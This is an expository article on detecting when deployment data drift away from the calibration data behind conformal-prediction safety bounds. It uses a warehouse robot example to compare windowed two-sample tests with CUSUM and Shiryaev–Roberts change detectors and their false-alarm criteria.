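# Detecting when deployment data no longer match the calibration data behind a statistical safety guarantee

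## What a statistical safety guarantee assumes about its data

A statistical safety guarantee is an upper limit on how often a system fails, computed from a sample of the system's past behaviour. Engineers use such guarantees for components that learn from data, such as neural networks that detect obstacles or estimate distances, because exhaustive mathematical verification of large networks is rarely feasible. The calculation assumes that the data the system meets in use follow the same distribution as the sample. If the lighting or the traffic changes, the limit may no longer hold, and the original calculation cannot reveal this. Sequential change detection, a branch of statistics, provides methods for detecting such changes as the data arrive.

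Every section uses the same example. A warehouse robot uses camera images to estimate the distance to the nearest obstacle. Before deployment, its engineers perform 999 independent runs, measure the true distances, and compute a bound that the robot's error should exceed in at most 5% of runs. A run in which the error exceeds the bound is a violation. Later the warehouse installs new lighting, and the violation rate rises to 15%. A monitor checks for such changes, and the operators accept an average of one false alarm per 10,000 runs.

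### Computing the bound

The engineers use split conformal prediction, which splits the data into two parts. One part trains the estimator, and the other, the calibration data, sets the bound. With n calibration runs and a permitted violation rate α, the procedure is as follows.

1. Train the distance estimator and then leave it unchanged.
2. For each calibration run, record a score: the largest gap between estimated and true distance at any moment of the run.
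3. Sort the n scores from smallest to largest.
4. Take as the bound q the score in position k = ⌈(1 − α)(n + 1)⌉, where the brackets mean rounding up.

For the robot, k = 0.95 × 1,000 = 950, so q is the 950th smallest of the 999 scores. *Formal Verification and Control with Conformal Prediction* (Lindemann, Zhao and colleagues, 2024), a survey for autonomous systems, gives the minimum amount of data as n ≥ (1 − α)/α, which is 19 runs at α = 5%. With fewer runs, k is larger than n and the only valid bound is infinity.

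The proof that q works assumes that no two of the 1,000 scores (the 999 old ones and the next run's) are equal, and that the scores are exchangeable, meaning that their joint distribution stays the same under any reordering. Independent draws from one distribution are the standard example, but names drawn from a hat without replacement are also exchangeable, though not independent. The new score is then equally likely to take any rank from 1 to 1,000. It exceeds q exactly when at least 950 old scores lie below it, which gives it a rank of 951 or more. The new run therefore stays within the bound when its score ranks from 1 to 950, which has a probability of exactly 95%. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2024) proves more generally that the probability is at least 1 − α, and that it equals k/(n + 1) when ties never occur.

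The argument doesn't depend on the quality of the estimator. A poor estimator produces large scores and therefore a large q, which is useless for steering but still valid. The proof depends entirely on exchangeability, which alone makes every rank equally likely. Exchangeability is easy to lose. If the engineers try two estimators on the 999 runs and keep the one with the smaller errors, they have used the calibration scores, but not the new score, to choose the estimator, so the 95% guarantee no longer follows.

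### Two kinds of coverage

Coverage is the probability that the bound holds. The 95% just derived is marginal coverage, which averages over both the calibration runs and the new run. If we repeatedly drew 999 calibration runs, computed q and made one new run, the bound would hold in about 95% of repetitions. Lindemann and colleagues did this kind of repetition in simulation for a robot that had to reach two places known only through noisy sensors. They drew fresh calibration data 500 times, and the sensor-error bound held in 96.3% of repetitions with 100 calibration samples, 94.7% with 500 and 95.7% with 1,000. Chance alone moves such a percentage by about one point, so the results are consistent with the theory.

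A real warehouse calibrates once, which fixes both q and the share of future runs that will stay within q, although nobody knows that share. This share is the coverage given the calibration set. If the runs are independent and the scores continuous, each score's percentile in the true score distribution is uniform between 0 and 1. The coverage is the k-th smallest of n such percentiles, so over possible calibration sets it follows a Beta(k, n + 1 − k) distribution. For the robot that is Beta(950, 50), with mean 0.95, variance α(1 − α)/(n + 2), and a standard deviation of about 0.7 percentage points.

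So the robot's true violation rate is probably between 3.6% and 6.4% before anything has changed, and it is above 5% for a little under half of all calibration sets. *Conformal Prediction via Transported Beta Laws* (2026) notes that the usual guarantee controls only the mean of this distribution, while the lower tail determines how often a bad calibration set occurs. This matters for a monitor because a robot that violates its bound in 6% of runs may be operating under the same conditions as during calibration.

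Engineers can guard against an unlucky calibration set by choosing a higher rank. To keep the true violation rate at or below 5% for 99% of calibration sets, they need roughly the 965th smallest of the 999 scores, according to the Beta distribution. Two simpler formulas in the survey by Lindemann and colleagues give the 981st and the 999th, which is the largest. Exchangeability is not enough for this kind of coverage. Angelopoulos and colleagues point out that the distribution of the calibration scores must also get close to the true one as their number grows, which independence ensures.

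In a case similar to the running example, *Perceive With Confidence* (Dixit, Mei and colleagues, 2024) calibrated the obstacle detector of a robot dog at Princeton on about 400 indoor environments. The detector draws boxes around furniture, and an environment's score is the smallest enlargement that makes the boxes enclose every real object from every viewpoint considered. The paper chose the rank from the Beta distribution so that the detector's error limit holds for 99% of calibration sets.

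Conformal prediction is one way to turn a sample into a bound. The warehouse engineers could instead fix an error limit in advance, make 999 test runs and count failures. Suppose they count 50, a rate of 5.0%. Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far an average of independent observations strays from its expected value, then puts the true rate below 9.8% with 99% confidence. The Clopper–Pearson bound, which uses the binomial distribution directly, lowers that figure to about 6.9%. Lindemann and colleagues also review scenario optimisation, which designs a controller against a set of sampled situations and bounds how often it will break its constraints in new ones, and PAC-Bayes theory, which bounds the error of randomised predictors. These methods give bounds of different sizes, but all of them assume that their samples are independent draws from the distribution the system will face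 in use.

### How the assumption fails

Let X stand for what the camera records and Y for the true distance. Their joint distribution can change in several ways.

In a covariate shift, the distribution of X changes, while the distribution of Y for a given X stays the same. New lighting can cause such a shift if it makes dim images more common but any particular image still corresponds to the same distance. Suppose that 90% of calibration runs were bright, with a violation rate of 2.5%, and 10% were dim, with a rate of 27.5%, for an average of 5%. If the new lamps make half of all runs dim, the average rises to 15%, although the robot performs no worse than before in either kind of light. The calibration data contained too many easy runs to represent the new mixture, so q is too low.

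Label shift is the reverse case, in which the distribution of Y changes but the distribution of images at each distance does not. This happens if the operators clear the aisles so that the nearest obstacle is usually far away, where the estimator makes its largest errors. The shift is easy to miss because each image looks ordinary. *Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification* (2025) demonstrates it by resampling a normal test set to change the class proportions. This alone broke the coverage guarantee, which holds on average over the classes and not within each one.

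Under concept shift, the relation between X and Y changes. If a technician fits a longer lens, obstacles look larger, and an image that used to correspond to an obstacle two metres away now corresponds to one three metres away. The images may still look familiar even though the estimates are wrong throughout.

Real changes often mix these types. *Robust Conformal Prediction for STL Runtime Verification under Distribution Shift* (Zhao, Hoxha and colleagues, 2023) shows a robot arm that handles a box next to a person and fails at the task once the person behaves differently and the box is in a different place. Moving from a simulator to reality can change almost everything at once.

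The robot can also cause the shift. A planner that relies on the calibrated detector steers differently from the planner that collected the data, so its camera reaches unfamiliar viewpoints. Dixit and colleagues compared their method with one that calibrated on errors averaged over viewpoints and did not account for this effect. In 100 new simulated environments, drawn from the same distribution as the calibration environments, the averaging method missed obstacles more often than permitted at every error limit they tried. Their method, which calibrates on the error at the worst viewpoint in each environment, stayed within the limit. Using the worst case removes the dependence on the planner, but new environments must still come from the same distribution as the calibration environments.

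Some shifts in the data do no harm. *WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025), which presents a method for monitoring deployed AI systems, calls a shift benign if it moves the data towards cases that the model handles well. For example, brighter lamps might lower the robot's violation rate to 3%. The deployment data would no longer be exchangeable with the calibration data, but the 5% limit would still hold. An alarm about changed data is therefore a reason to doubt the guarantee, but it does not prove that the robot has become unsafe.

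Shifts also differ in speed. *Optimal training-conditional regret for online conformal prediction* (Liang, Ren and Chen, 2026) separates abrupt changes, between which the distribution stays constant, from smooth drift. New lamps installed overnight cause an abrupt change, while dust settling on the lens over months causes drift. Under drift, the calibration data gradually become less relevant, and no single run marks the break.

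### Checking the assumption during operation

The engineers cannot settle the question before deployment, because the assumption concerns data that do not yet exist. A check in the first week would also miss a change in the lamps in the third month. Prinster and colleagues argue more generally that monitoring of AI systems has to continue after release, because nobody can foresee every condition of use. They treat exchangeability as a null hypothesis, the default claim that a statistical test is designed to refute, and each new observation adds evidence for or against it.

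A monitor of this kind processes the runs one by one and raises an alarm at some run T to signal that the data no longer match the calibration data. The changepoint ν is the unknown time after which the data follow a different distribution. The detection delay, T − ν, is the number of runs from the changepoint to the alarm. If the lighting changes after run 2,000 and the alarm comes at run 2,060, the delay is 60 runs. An alarm at or before the changepoint is a false alarm.

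Statisticians measure false alarms in two ways. The average run length, ARL = E∞[T], is the expected time to the first false alarm, where the subscript ∞ means that no change ever happens. The warehouse operators require an ARL of 10,000 runs, which for a robot that makes 100 runs a day is one false alarm every 100 days on average. The probability of false alarm, PFA = P∞(T < ∞), is the probability of ever raising an alarm when nothing changes. With a PFA of 1%, about one robot in a hundred would raise a false alarm at some point in an unlimited working life. A finite ARL means that a false alarm is certain eventually, so the warehouse monitor has a PFA of 1. A PFA below 1 therefore requires an infinite ARL, and this stricter standard slows detection.

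Total variation distance measures the size of a change. If P is the distribution before the change and Q is the distribution after it, the distance is TV(P, Q) = sup |P(A) − Q(A)|, the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any event A. If the monitor records only whether each run was a violation, the probability of a violation is 5% before the change and 15% after it, so the distance is 0.10. The distance for the full camera data is at least as large, since a violation is only one of the events compared. The violation rate can therefore rise by at most TV(P, Q).

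The KL (Kullback–Leibler) divergence measures how fast evidence of the change accumulates. It is the average log-likelihood ratio, KL(Q‖P) = Σ Q(x) ln(Q(x)/P(x)), where x runs over the possible observations and an integral replaces the sum for continuous data. After the lighting change, a violation is three times as probable as before, so each one adds ln 3 ≈ 1.10 to the evidence. A run without a violation subtracts about 0.11. Weighted by their new frequencies of 15% and 85%, these contributions average 0.070 per run, so it takes about 33 runs for the evidence to favour the changed distribution by a factor of ten.

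## Comparing a recent window of data with the calibration data

The most direct way to check whether data have changed is to compare recent runs with the calibration runs. A two-sample test does this by starting from the null hypothesis that both sets of runs come from the same distribution, and rejecting it if they differ more than chance would explain.

1. Keep a reference set, which for the robot is the 999 calibration runs.
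2. Choose a window length w, the number of recent runs to compare with the reference set.
3. Choose a statistic that grows as the two samples become less alike.
4. Choose a threshold that the statistic rarely exceeds when nothing has changed. The probability of exceeding it by chance is the level of the test.
5. Compute the statistic on the latest w runs. If it exceeds the threshold, raise an alarm; otherwise collect new data and repeat.

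The monitor can wait for w new runs before each test, or slide the window forward one run at a time. Either way, memory and computing time per step stay constant however long the robot works. Wang and Xie (2022), in *Sequential change-point detection*, weigh this advantage against the loss of older evidence.

The reference set can be fixed, or it can follow just behind the recent window. *Beyond Marginal Monitoring* (Pullu, Arslan and colleagues, 2026), which compares shift tests at the Turkish online retailer Trendyol, uses both kinds. A monitor for a safety guarantee needs a fixed reference, because a moving one can miss gradual change. If dust slowly covers the camera lens, each week's images resemble the previous week's even as they move further from the calibration data.

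### Three statistics

The Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) test compares one number per run, such as the robot's error score or the average brightness of its images. Let F_ref(z) be the share of reference runs with a value of at most z, and F_win(z) the same share in the window. The statistic is the largest gap between the two curves:

Z = sup_z |F_ref(z) − F_win(z)|

With n reference runs and a window of w runs, the threshold at the 5% level is about 1.36 √(1/n + 1/w), which is about 0.14 for n = 999 and w = 110. The new lighting lowers the share of runs within the bound from 95% to 85%, a gap of 0.10, so the test will often miss the change unless the scores differ more elsewhere. A window of about 230 runs lowers the threshold to 0.10. With only 999 reference runs, no window can lower it below 0.043, so the 0.02 gap from a rise in the violation rate from 5% to 7% is below the threshold at any window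 length.

Camera images have too many dimensions for a single curve. Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) uses a kernel κ(x, x′), a function that measures how similar two inputs are. Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018), in *Failing Loudly*, use κ(x, x′) = exp(−‖x − x′‖²/σ), with σ set to the median distance between inputs. For reference inputs x and recent inputs x′, the estimate is:

MMD² = 1/(n(n − 1)) Σ_{i≠j} κ(x_i, x_j) + 1/(w(w − 1)) Σ_{i≠j} κ(x′_i, x′_j) − 2/(nw) Σ_{i,j} κ(x_i, x′_j)

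The statistic is the average similarity among old inputs, plus the average similarity among new inputs, minus twice the average similarity between old and new inputs. It stays near zero if the distributions match. To find the threshold, a permutation test pools the inputs, shuffles the labels "old" and "new" many times and recomputes the statistic each time. If all the inputs are exchangeable, the statistic from the real labels is equally likely to take any rank among those from the shuffled labels.

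The third method trains a classifier to tell old data from new. Half of each sample serves for training. On the other half, with m inputs, the statistic is the accuracy:

acc = (number of correct answers)/m

If nothing has changed and the two samples are of equal size, the classifier has a 50% chance of being right on each held-out run, so a binomial test gives the threshold for its accuracy. The accuracy also indicates the size of the change, since no classifier's expected accuracy can exceed (1 + TV(P, Q))/2. *Latent Two-Sample Testing for Fair Autonomous Vehicle Road Evaluation* (2026) bases its measure of changed road conditions on this accuracy. If the warehouse monitor records only violations, the total variation distance of 0.10 limits the expected accuracy to 55%. Detecting the difference between 55% and 50% with 90% probability, in a test at the 5% level, takes about 850 held-out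 runs. If the monitor records full images, the two samples may be much easier to tell apart, because a network can immediately recognise the new lamps.

### Repeating the test

A 5% level is the false-alarm probability for a single test. Over 24 independent tests, the probability of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95²⁴, or about 71%. If each test uses a separate window of 110 runs, a false alarm occurs every 2,200 runs on average, but the operators accept only one per 10,000.

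Podkopaev and Ramdas (2022), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, showed by simulation that checking a bound repeatedly can push its error rate above the intended limit. They drew zeros and ones with a true mean of 0.6 and used the normal approximation to compute a lower bound on the mean, which should exceed the true mean at most 10% of the time. The bound met this limit when they checked it once, at a sample size fixed in advance. When they recomputed it as data arrived, up to 1,000 observations, the share of sequences in which it exceeded the true mean at least once quickly passed 10%. A bound from a betting method, which underlies their own monitor, stayed within the limit in both cases.

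False alarms come sooner when the monitor checks overlapping windows instead of separate ones. Suppose it raises an alarm at 12 or more violations in 110 runs. If the violation rate stays at 5%, 0.9% of windows reach that threshold, so separate windows produce a false alarm about every 12,000 runs. If the monitor instead checks the latest 110 runs after every run, a standard approximation for sliding counts puts the average wait for a false alarm at roughly 3,000 runs. The wait would be only about 110 runs if the checks were independent, but successive windows share 109 of their 110 runs, so false alarms come in clusters with long quiet stretches between them. To bring the average wait back above 10,000 runs, the engineers must raise the threshold from 12 violations to 14.

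In *Sequential Control of False Positives in Online Change Point Detection*, Martin, Satterthwaite and Barnett (2026) measured the same effect in simulated daily monitoring. Fourteen overlapping tests at the 5% level gave at least one false alarm in 31% of cases with one variable and 26% with ten, compared with the 51% expected from independent tests.

Nguyen and Wang (2026) prove in *Statistical process control via p-values* that repeating a test at level α gives an average of at least (1 + 1/α)/2 tests before a false alarm, however the tests depend on each other. Under this bound, a monitor that tests after every run would need α = 0.005% to guarantee an average of 10,000 runs before a false alarm. The bound improves to 1/α if each test's false-alarm probability stays at or below α whatever the earlier data were.

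Nguyen and Wang also apply the better bound to a reused reference set, but in that case it holds only on average over reference sets. The warehouse has only one reference set, and if that set is unrepresentative, it biases every test in the same direction. Suppose the robot's true violation rate has been 6.4% from the start, which is near the limit of what chance could plausibly explain. The 110-run window then reaches 12 violations 4.9% of the time, and a false alarm comes every 2,200 runs on average instead of every 12,000. For this reason, *High-Dimensional Robust Change-Point Detection via Angular Kernel Statistics* (2026) states its average run length for the reference block actually drawn.

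The Bonferroni correction, the usual remedy for repeated testing, divides the permitted error probability by the number of tests. To keep the chance of any false alarm in 24 tests below 5%, each test must have a false-alarm probability of about 0.2%. For the 110-run window, this raises the threshold from 10 violations to 14. The chance of detection in one window then falls from 98% to 79% for a 15% violation rate, and from 24% to 2% for a 7% rate.

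When tests overlap, a Bonferroni correction is stricter than necessary. In one-variable simulations by Martin and colleagues, a correction that allowed a 20% chance of a false alarm over 14 days produced a false alarm in only 11% of cases. It detected a shift of one standard deviation 45% of the time, while a threshold they calibrated by simulating the overlapping tests detected it 57% of the time.

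A monitor with no planned end can't divide its total error level by the number of tests, because that number isn't fixed in advance. Podkopaev and Ramdas tried giving the i-th test a level proportional to 1/i², with the levels summing to 10%. The resulting bound was looser than the betting bound throughout.

Simulation can also correct for changes in the false-alarm rate over time. *Sequential Multivariate Change Detection with Calibrated and Memoryless False Detection Rates* (Cobb, Van Looveren and Klaise, 2021) points out that with a constant threshold, the first full window has the highest risk of a false alarm, because later windows consist mostly of data that have already passed a test. Its method repeatedly splits the reference set into a smaller reference set and an artificial stream, then computes a separate threshold for each of the first w tests and a constant one for later tests.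 The average time to a false alarm came within about 1% of the target, while two earlier methods missed it by about 20%. *Change Detection in Probability Flow ODE* (2026) also calibrates its MMD threshold on sliding windows, but its proof of near-optimal delay covers only windows that don't overlap.

### Choosing the window length

Suppose the monitor counts violations in separate windows, allows one false alarm per 10,000 runs, and should have a 90% chance of detecting a change from one window of data collected entirely after the change. Each window must then contain about 110 runs to distinguish a 15% violation rate from a 5% rate, and about 1,000 runs to distinguish 7% from 5%.

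| Window | Alarm at | Average runs to a false alarm | Chance of detecting 15% | Chance of detecting 7% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 110 runs | 12 violations | 12,000 | 91% | 8% |
| 1,000 runs | 60 violations | 11,500 | over 99% | 90% |

These figures treat the 5% rate as known, but the true rate is uncertain, and this matters most for the long window. A robot whose true rate had been 6.4% all along would set off the 60-violation alarm in about seven windows out of ten.

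The short window will usually miss the smaller change and need about 12 attempts to find it. The long window is slow to detect the larger change. If the long windows don't overlap, the monitor checks only once every ten days, and the robot may have committed 150 violations by then. Sliding the window helps only partly, because old runs dilute the new ones. One hundred runs after the lamps change, the 1,000-run window still contains 900 runs from before the change, so its expected violation rate is only 6%, compared with 14% for the 110-run window.

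*Window-Limited CUSUM for Sequential Change Detection* (2022) gives a theoretical minimum window length of ln(ARL)/KL for tests that know both distributions and use only the data in the window, if they are to achieve the best possible delay as false alarms become rare. For an ARL of 10,000, this is about 130 runs for a rise to 15%, close to the count above, but about 2,400 for a rise to 7%. The second figure is much larger than 1,000 because the theory describes very rare false alarms and almost certain detection. The 1,000-run window is tested only ten times in 10,000 runs, so each test can have a false-alarm probability of almost 10%, and the test still misses one change in ten.

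*Optimal Online Change Detection via Random Fourier Features* (2025) notes that the best window length depends on the distance between the old and new distributions, and that a longer window can delay detection. Engineers rarely know in advance how large a change will be. Running several lengths in parallel covers more cases, but it adds tests, and each length needs its own threshold. *Towards Universal Representation-Based Process Control* (2026) found that pooling reference windows of different lengths made false alarms too frequent at some lengths and too rare at others. The same would happen if the warehouse compared whole days that had different numbers of runs.

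### Comparisons of shift tests

In an influential early study, Rabanser and colleagues compared methods for detecting shifts on two sets of small images, MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (objects and animals). They altered the test sets with noise, rotations, adversarial changes and missing classes, then ran single tests at the 5% level on 10 to 10,000 images. The best method overall applied a KS test to each of an image classifier's ten output probabilities and combined the results with a Bonferroni correction. It detected 47% of the shifts with 100 images and 70% with 1,000. The best MMD variant detected 43% and 61%, and a classifier trained to tell old images from new detected 21% and 51%.

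These averages hide large differences. With 100 images, the best method found 82% of the large shifts but only 14% of the small ones. The tests also flagged the original division of MNIST into training and test images, in which the sixes slant differently, although this difference did not harm the digit classifier.

*Window-Based Distribution Shift Detection for Deep Neural Networks* (2022) beat the KS approach on ImageNet, a much larger image collection, across a wide range of window sizes. *Zero-Flow Two-Sample Tests* (2026) detected the difference between CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-10.1, a newer test set for the same task, almost every time, and outperformed competing kernel and classifier tests.

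Pullu and colleagues reproduced the detection rates from *Failing Loudly* to within 3 to 5 percentage points on average. They also tested artificial streams where only the relation between inputs and labels changed. KS tests on each column separately missed every shift in two of five families, even though the label was one of the columns. Kernel tests on all columns together detected every shift.

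They then added artificial changes to a Trendyol table of 137.5 million rows. The KS test raised an alarm at every position, whether or not the data there had changed, because some columns resembled serial numbers and the reference data came from the first rows of the table. An approximate form of MMD, with a threshold calibrated on unchanged data, found 80.4% of the positions with strong changes at a false-alarm rate of 3.2%. It could not reliably find changes that affected fewer than 0.6% of the labels.

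### Where windowed tests remain reasonable

A window of recent data suits a monitor whose alarm is useful only if it comes within a deadline after a change. *Probability-Maximizing Change Detection* (Tajer and Heydari, 2026) studies the probability of an alarm within the first ξ observations after a change, for a given average time to a false alarm. If the alarm must come at the first observation after the change, the best test looks at one observation at a time. For longer deadlines, the test with the highest average probability of meeting the deadline uses only the last ξ observations. Both results require independent data and known distributions before and after the change.

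Windows also work well for a small number of planned checks. An engineer who audits the robot four times a year can divide the error probability by four and lose little power. With two-sample tests by betting, the engineer does not have to fix the number of checks in advance.

Comparing windows also works well for large changes in complex inputs, provided that the threshold accounts for the overlap between successive windows. Cobb and colleagues tested their method on tissue scans, using scans from three hospitals as the reference and then switching to scans from a fourth. They used a sliding window of 100 scans and aimed for one false alarm every 5,000 scans on average. Without a change, false alarms came every 4,949 scans on average. After the switch, the alarm came within 53 scans on average, before new scans had filled the window. Their method of setting the threshold assumes independent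 observations, so it does not apply to successive camera frames from a single run.

Windows work least well for small, lasting changes, because the monitor discards each run after w steps even when evidence is still building. The method in *Window-Limited CUSUM for Sequential Change Detection* uses the window only to estimate the new distribution and keeps a running total of the evidence, so the window can be much shorter.

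## CUSUM, Shiryaev–Roberts and the shortest possible delay

The cumulative sum procedure (CUSUM), which E. S. Page published in 1954, replaces the window with a running total of the evidence for a change. The Shiryaev–Roberts (SR) procedure, from the 1960s, uses a slightly different total. Both start from the likelihood ratio of each new run, Λ = Q(x)/P(x), where Q is the new distribution and P is the old one. For the robot, Λ is 0.15/0.05 = 3 after a violation and 0.85/0.95 ≈ 0.895 after a safe run. The natural logarithms of these ratios are 1.10 and −0.11.

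CUSUM: W_t = max(0, W_{t−1} + ln Λ_t), with W_0 = 0 and an alarm when W_t ≥ b

SR: R_t = (1 + R_{t−1}) Λ_t, with R_0 = 0 and an alarm when R_t ≥ A

To guarantee an ARL of at least 10,000 runs, the engineers set A = 10,000 and b = ln 10,000 ≈ 9.21. Six runs might go as follows.

| Run | Outcome | CUSUM total W | SR total R |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | safe | 0 | 0.89 |
| 2 | violation | 1.10 | 5.68 |
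| 3 | safe | 0.99 | 5.98 |
| 4 | safe | 0.88 | 6.25 |
| 5 | violation | 1.97 | 21.74 |
| 6 | safe | 1.86 | 20.34 |

The two totals differ in how they account for the unknown changepoint. Wang and Xie show that W is the largest log-likelihood ratio over all the runs at which the change could have begun, or zero if all of them are negative, while R is the sum of the likelihood ratios over the same runs. After run 2, for instance, the likelihood ratio is 0.895 × 3 = 2.68 for a change that began with run 1, and 3 for a change that began with run 2, so R = 5.68.

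The reset at zero makes a window unnecessary. Without it, the CUSUM total would fall by an average of 0.051 per run while nothing changed, and would stand near −101 after 2,000 runs. If the lamps then changed, the total would take more than 1,400 runs to climb back to zero. With the reset, W reaches zero only when no stretch of runs ending at the present favours a change. No earlier starting point can later give stronger evidence than starting afresh, so the monitor can discard them all. The total then covers whatever stretch of recent runs gives the strongest evidence, whether that is 5 runs or 1,000, and the monitor stores only one number.

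### From the threshold to the delay

Wang and Xie prove the false-alarm guarantee by dividing time into cycles. A cycle starts with W at zero and ends when W either returns to zero or reaches b. If nothing has changed, the average of Λ is exactly 1 (0.05 × 3 + 0.95 × 0.895), so the product of the likelihood ratios within a cycle also averages 1. A nonnegative quantity with an average of 1 reaches e^b with probability at most e^(−b), which is one in 10,000. A false alarm therefore takes at least 10,000 cycles on average, and at least 10,000 runs, because each cycle lasts at least one run.

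After the lighting change, W gains 0.070 per run on average, which is the KL divergence. It therefore takes about 9.21/0.070 = 131 runs to climb from zero to 9.21. Those runs include about 20 violations on average, compared with six or seven in 131 runs under the old lighting.

The guarantee understates the ARL. A cycle lasts about two runs on average and reaches the threshold with a probability of about one in 145,000, so the ARL is about 300,000 runs. Engineers could use simulation to lower the threshold to about 5.8, which would reduce the ARL to the required 10,000 and the expected delay to about 75 runs. The SR threshold gives an ARL much closer to the requirement. When nothing has changed, R_t − t averages zero, so the ARL equals the average value of R at the alarm, which is at least 10,000, and about 15,000 once we include R's overshoot of the threshold.

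### The best possible worst case

The delay depends on when the change happens and on what the monitor has seen before. To compare monitors, statisticians take a worst case, and the two standard definitions come from Gary Lorden (1971) and Moshe Pollak (1985):

Lorden: J_L = sup_ν ess sup E_ν[(T − ν)⁺ | X_1, …, X_ν]

Pollak: J_P = sup_ν E_ν[T − ν | T > ν]

Here E_ν is the average when the change comes after run ν, and (T − ν)⁺ is the delay, or zero if the alarm came earlier. Lorden's criterion takes the worst changepoint and the worst history before it ("ess sup" means the largest value, ignoring histories of probability zero). Pollak's criterion also takes the worst changepoint, but averages over the histories in which no alarm has yet occurred. *E-detectors* (Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo, 2023) notes that Pollak's value is never larger than Lorden's.

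*Sequential change detection revisited* (2008) interprets the difference between Lorden's and Pollak's criteria in terms of what causes the change. Lorden's criterion allows the time of the change to depend on the observations in an unknown way, so it would suit a case where a robot knocks a lamp out of place after a series of bad estimates. Pollak's criterion fits a change with an outside cause, such as an electrician's scheduled visit.

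For CUSUM, the worst history is one that leaves W at zero just before the change. The expected delay is then the same as if the new lamps had been there from the first run, and both criteria give the same value. If the lamps change after a long period without any change, W will on average be slightly above zero by chance, which shortens the expected delay by about five runs.

Lorden showed that CUSUM's worst-case delay is the best possible to leading order as false alarms become rare. According to *Beyond boundaries* (2024), a review of Lorden's work, George Moustakides proved in 1986 that CUSUM minimises Lorden's criterion exactly, for every required ARL, if its threshold gives exactly that ARL. His theorem needs independent observations and full knowledge of both P and Q.

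Pollak's criterion has proved harder to optimise. CUSUM is optimal for it as false alarms become rare, and versions of SR with a carefully chosen starting value come even closer to the optimum. *Pollak's Minimax Quickest Change Detection* (Tajer, 2026) characterises the exact optimum for every finite ARL. The statistic has the SR form, except that the amount added at each step and the threshold can vary over time. In an example where the rate of ones rises from 25% to 50% and the ARL is two observations, the best rule has a worst-case delay of 1.5, while no standard SR rule gets below 2. Tajer's simple formula for such yes-or-no data covers only ARLs up to 1/p, which is 20 runs for the robot's 5% rate.

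In practice, the choice between CUSUM and SR depends on when changes tend to occur. *Beyond boundaries* cites a comparison in which CUSUM detected early changes faster. SR is exactly optimal when the change comes after a long series of false alarms, each followed by a restart. This may better describe a warehouse that runs its monitor for years.

### Why the delay grows with the logarithm of the ARL

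When false alarms are rare, no monitor can have a worst-case delay much shorter than ln(ARL)/KL. *Asymptotically optimal sequential change detection for bounded means* (Ram and Ramdas, 2026) proves this with an argument about blocks of time.

1. Take any rule with an ARL of γ and divide the runs into blocks of m runs.
2. In at least one block, the probability of a false alarm, given that none has come before, is at most m/γ. If it were higher in every block, false alarms would come sooner than every γ runs on average.
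3. Let the change happen at the start of that block.
4. If the log-likelihood ratio collected in the block is at most c, the change can multiply the probability of an alarm by at most e^c.
5. Over many runs, the log-likelihood ratio is close to m × KL. The probability of an alarm within the block is therefore at most about (m/γ) × e^(m × KL), which stays close to zero as long as m is clearly shorter than ln(γ)/KL.

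CUSUM attains this limit because its threshold is at most ln γ and its total climbs by KL per run, on average, after the change. The delay grows with the logarithm of γ because each run after the change multiplies the likelihood ratio by a roughly constant factor. Making the false-alarm requirement ten times stricter therefore adds about 33 runs to the delay.

The law gives only the leading term of the delay for very large ARLs, so a simulated threshold can reduce the robot's delay to 75 runs when the formula gives 131. Over 100 runs after the change, the evidence averages 7.0 with a standard deviation of 4.3, so chance still has a large effect. The formula is even less accurate for small changes. For a CUSUM designed to detect a rise from 5% to 7%, the KL divergence is only 0.0038 and the formula gives about 2,400 runs. With a threshold tuned to an ARL of 10,000, the expected delay is closer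 to 700.

### The price of limiting false alarms for all time

A PFA below 1 avoids the eventual false alarm that is certain with a finite ARL, but it makes late changes slower to detect. An ARL monitor can use the same threshold forever, so its worst-case delay is the same for a change in the first week as for one in the tenth year. A monitor with a PFA limit of 1% must spread that 1% over an unlimited future. Little of it can be left for late periods, so the monitor needs stronger evidence to raise an alarm then.

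Liu, Prinster and Orabona (2026), in *Monitoring for Shifts at Unknown Times*, prove that this cost is unavoidable, even for a monitor that knows P and Q. If the PFA is at most α, then for every large t there is a changepoint ν between t and 2t with

E_ν[(T − ν)⁺] ≥ ((1 − α)²/(4 KL)) × ln(t/α) − O(ln ln t)

where the last term grows far more slowly than the first. To see why, divide the period from t to 2t into t/d windows of d runs. The monitor can raise its first alarm in only one of them, so the false-alarm probabilities of the windows add up to at most α, and some window has a probability of at most αd/t. Suppose that the change happens at the start of this window and that the monitor should catch it within the window with probability q. The d new runs must then lift a probability of αd/t to q. Such a lift requires an average log-likelihood ratio of at least q × ln(t/(dα)) − ln 2, while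 the runs supply d × KL.

For the robot, with a PFA of 1% and t = 2,000, the inequality means that no monitor can have a 50% chance of detecting the change within 45 runs at every changepoint from t to 2t. With t = 2,000,000, the figure is 90 runs. The minimum delay therefore doubles when the change comes a thousand times later, which is tolerable for many systems. Liu and colleagues also built a monitor whose delay grows only logarithmically. In their simulations, the median delay rose by 2.2 to 3.8 observations each time the changepoint was made 2.7 times later.

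An ARL requirement is more natural for the warehouse, where a false alarm leads to an inspection. A PFA limit makes more sense if an alarm permanently withdraws the robot from service.

### Mei's objection to the average run length

Suppose a monitor tosses a coin at the start and raises an alarm at run 1 on heads or run 19,999 on tails. Its ARL is 10,000, as required, yet half of all robots get a false alarm on their first run. In 2008 the statistician Yajun Mei questioned whether the ARL is always an informative criterion. *Universality of e-detectors for ARL control* (Ramdas, 2026) summarises the concern that a large ARL can hide a substantial risk of early false alarms.

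Such rules can also make detection look impossibly fast. *A complete characterization of sequential testability and change detectability in i.i.d. models* (Ramdas, 2026) constructs a problem in which evidence cannot accumulate at any positive rate, but a rule can still meet any ARL target with a worst-case delay of at most two observations. Also requiring the probability of a false alarm by run n to stay below n/γ for every n rules this out. The e-detectors of the next section satisfy this bound automatically. For the warehouse, it would limit the probability of a false alarm in the first 1,000 runs to 10%.

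The objection matters little for CUSUM and SR when the data are independent and P is known. *Asymptotic Exponentiality of the Distribution of First Exit Times* proves that the time to a false alarm is then approximately exponential if the threshold is high, so the average determines the whole distribution. With an ARL of 10,000, the probability of a false alarm in the next 1,000 runs is about 9.5% at any point before the first alarm.

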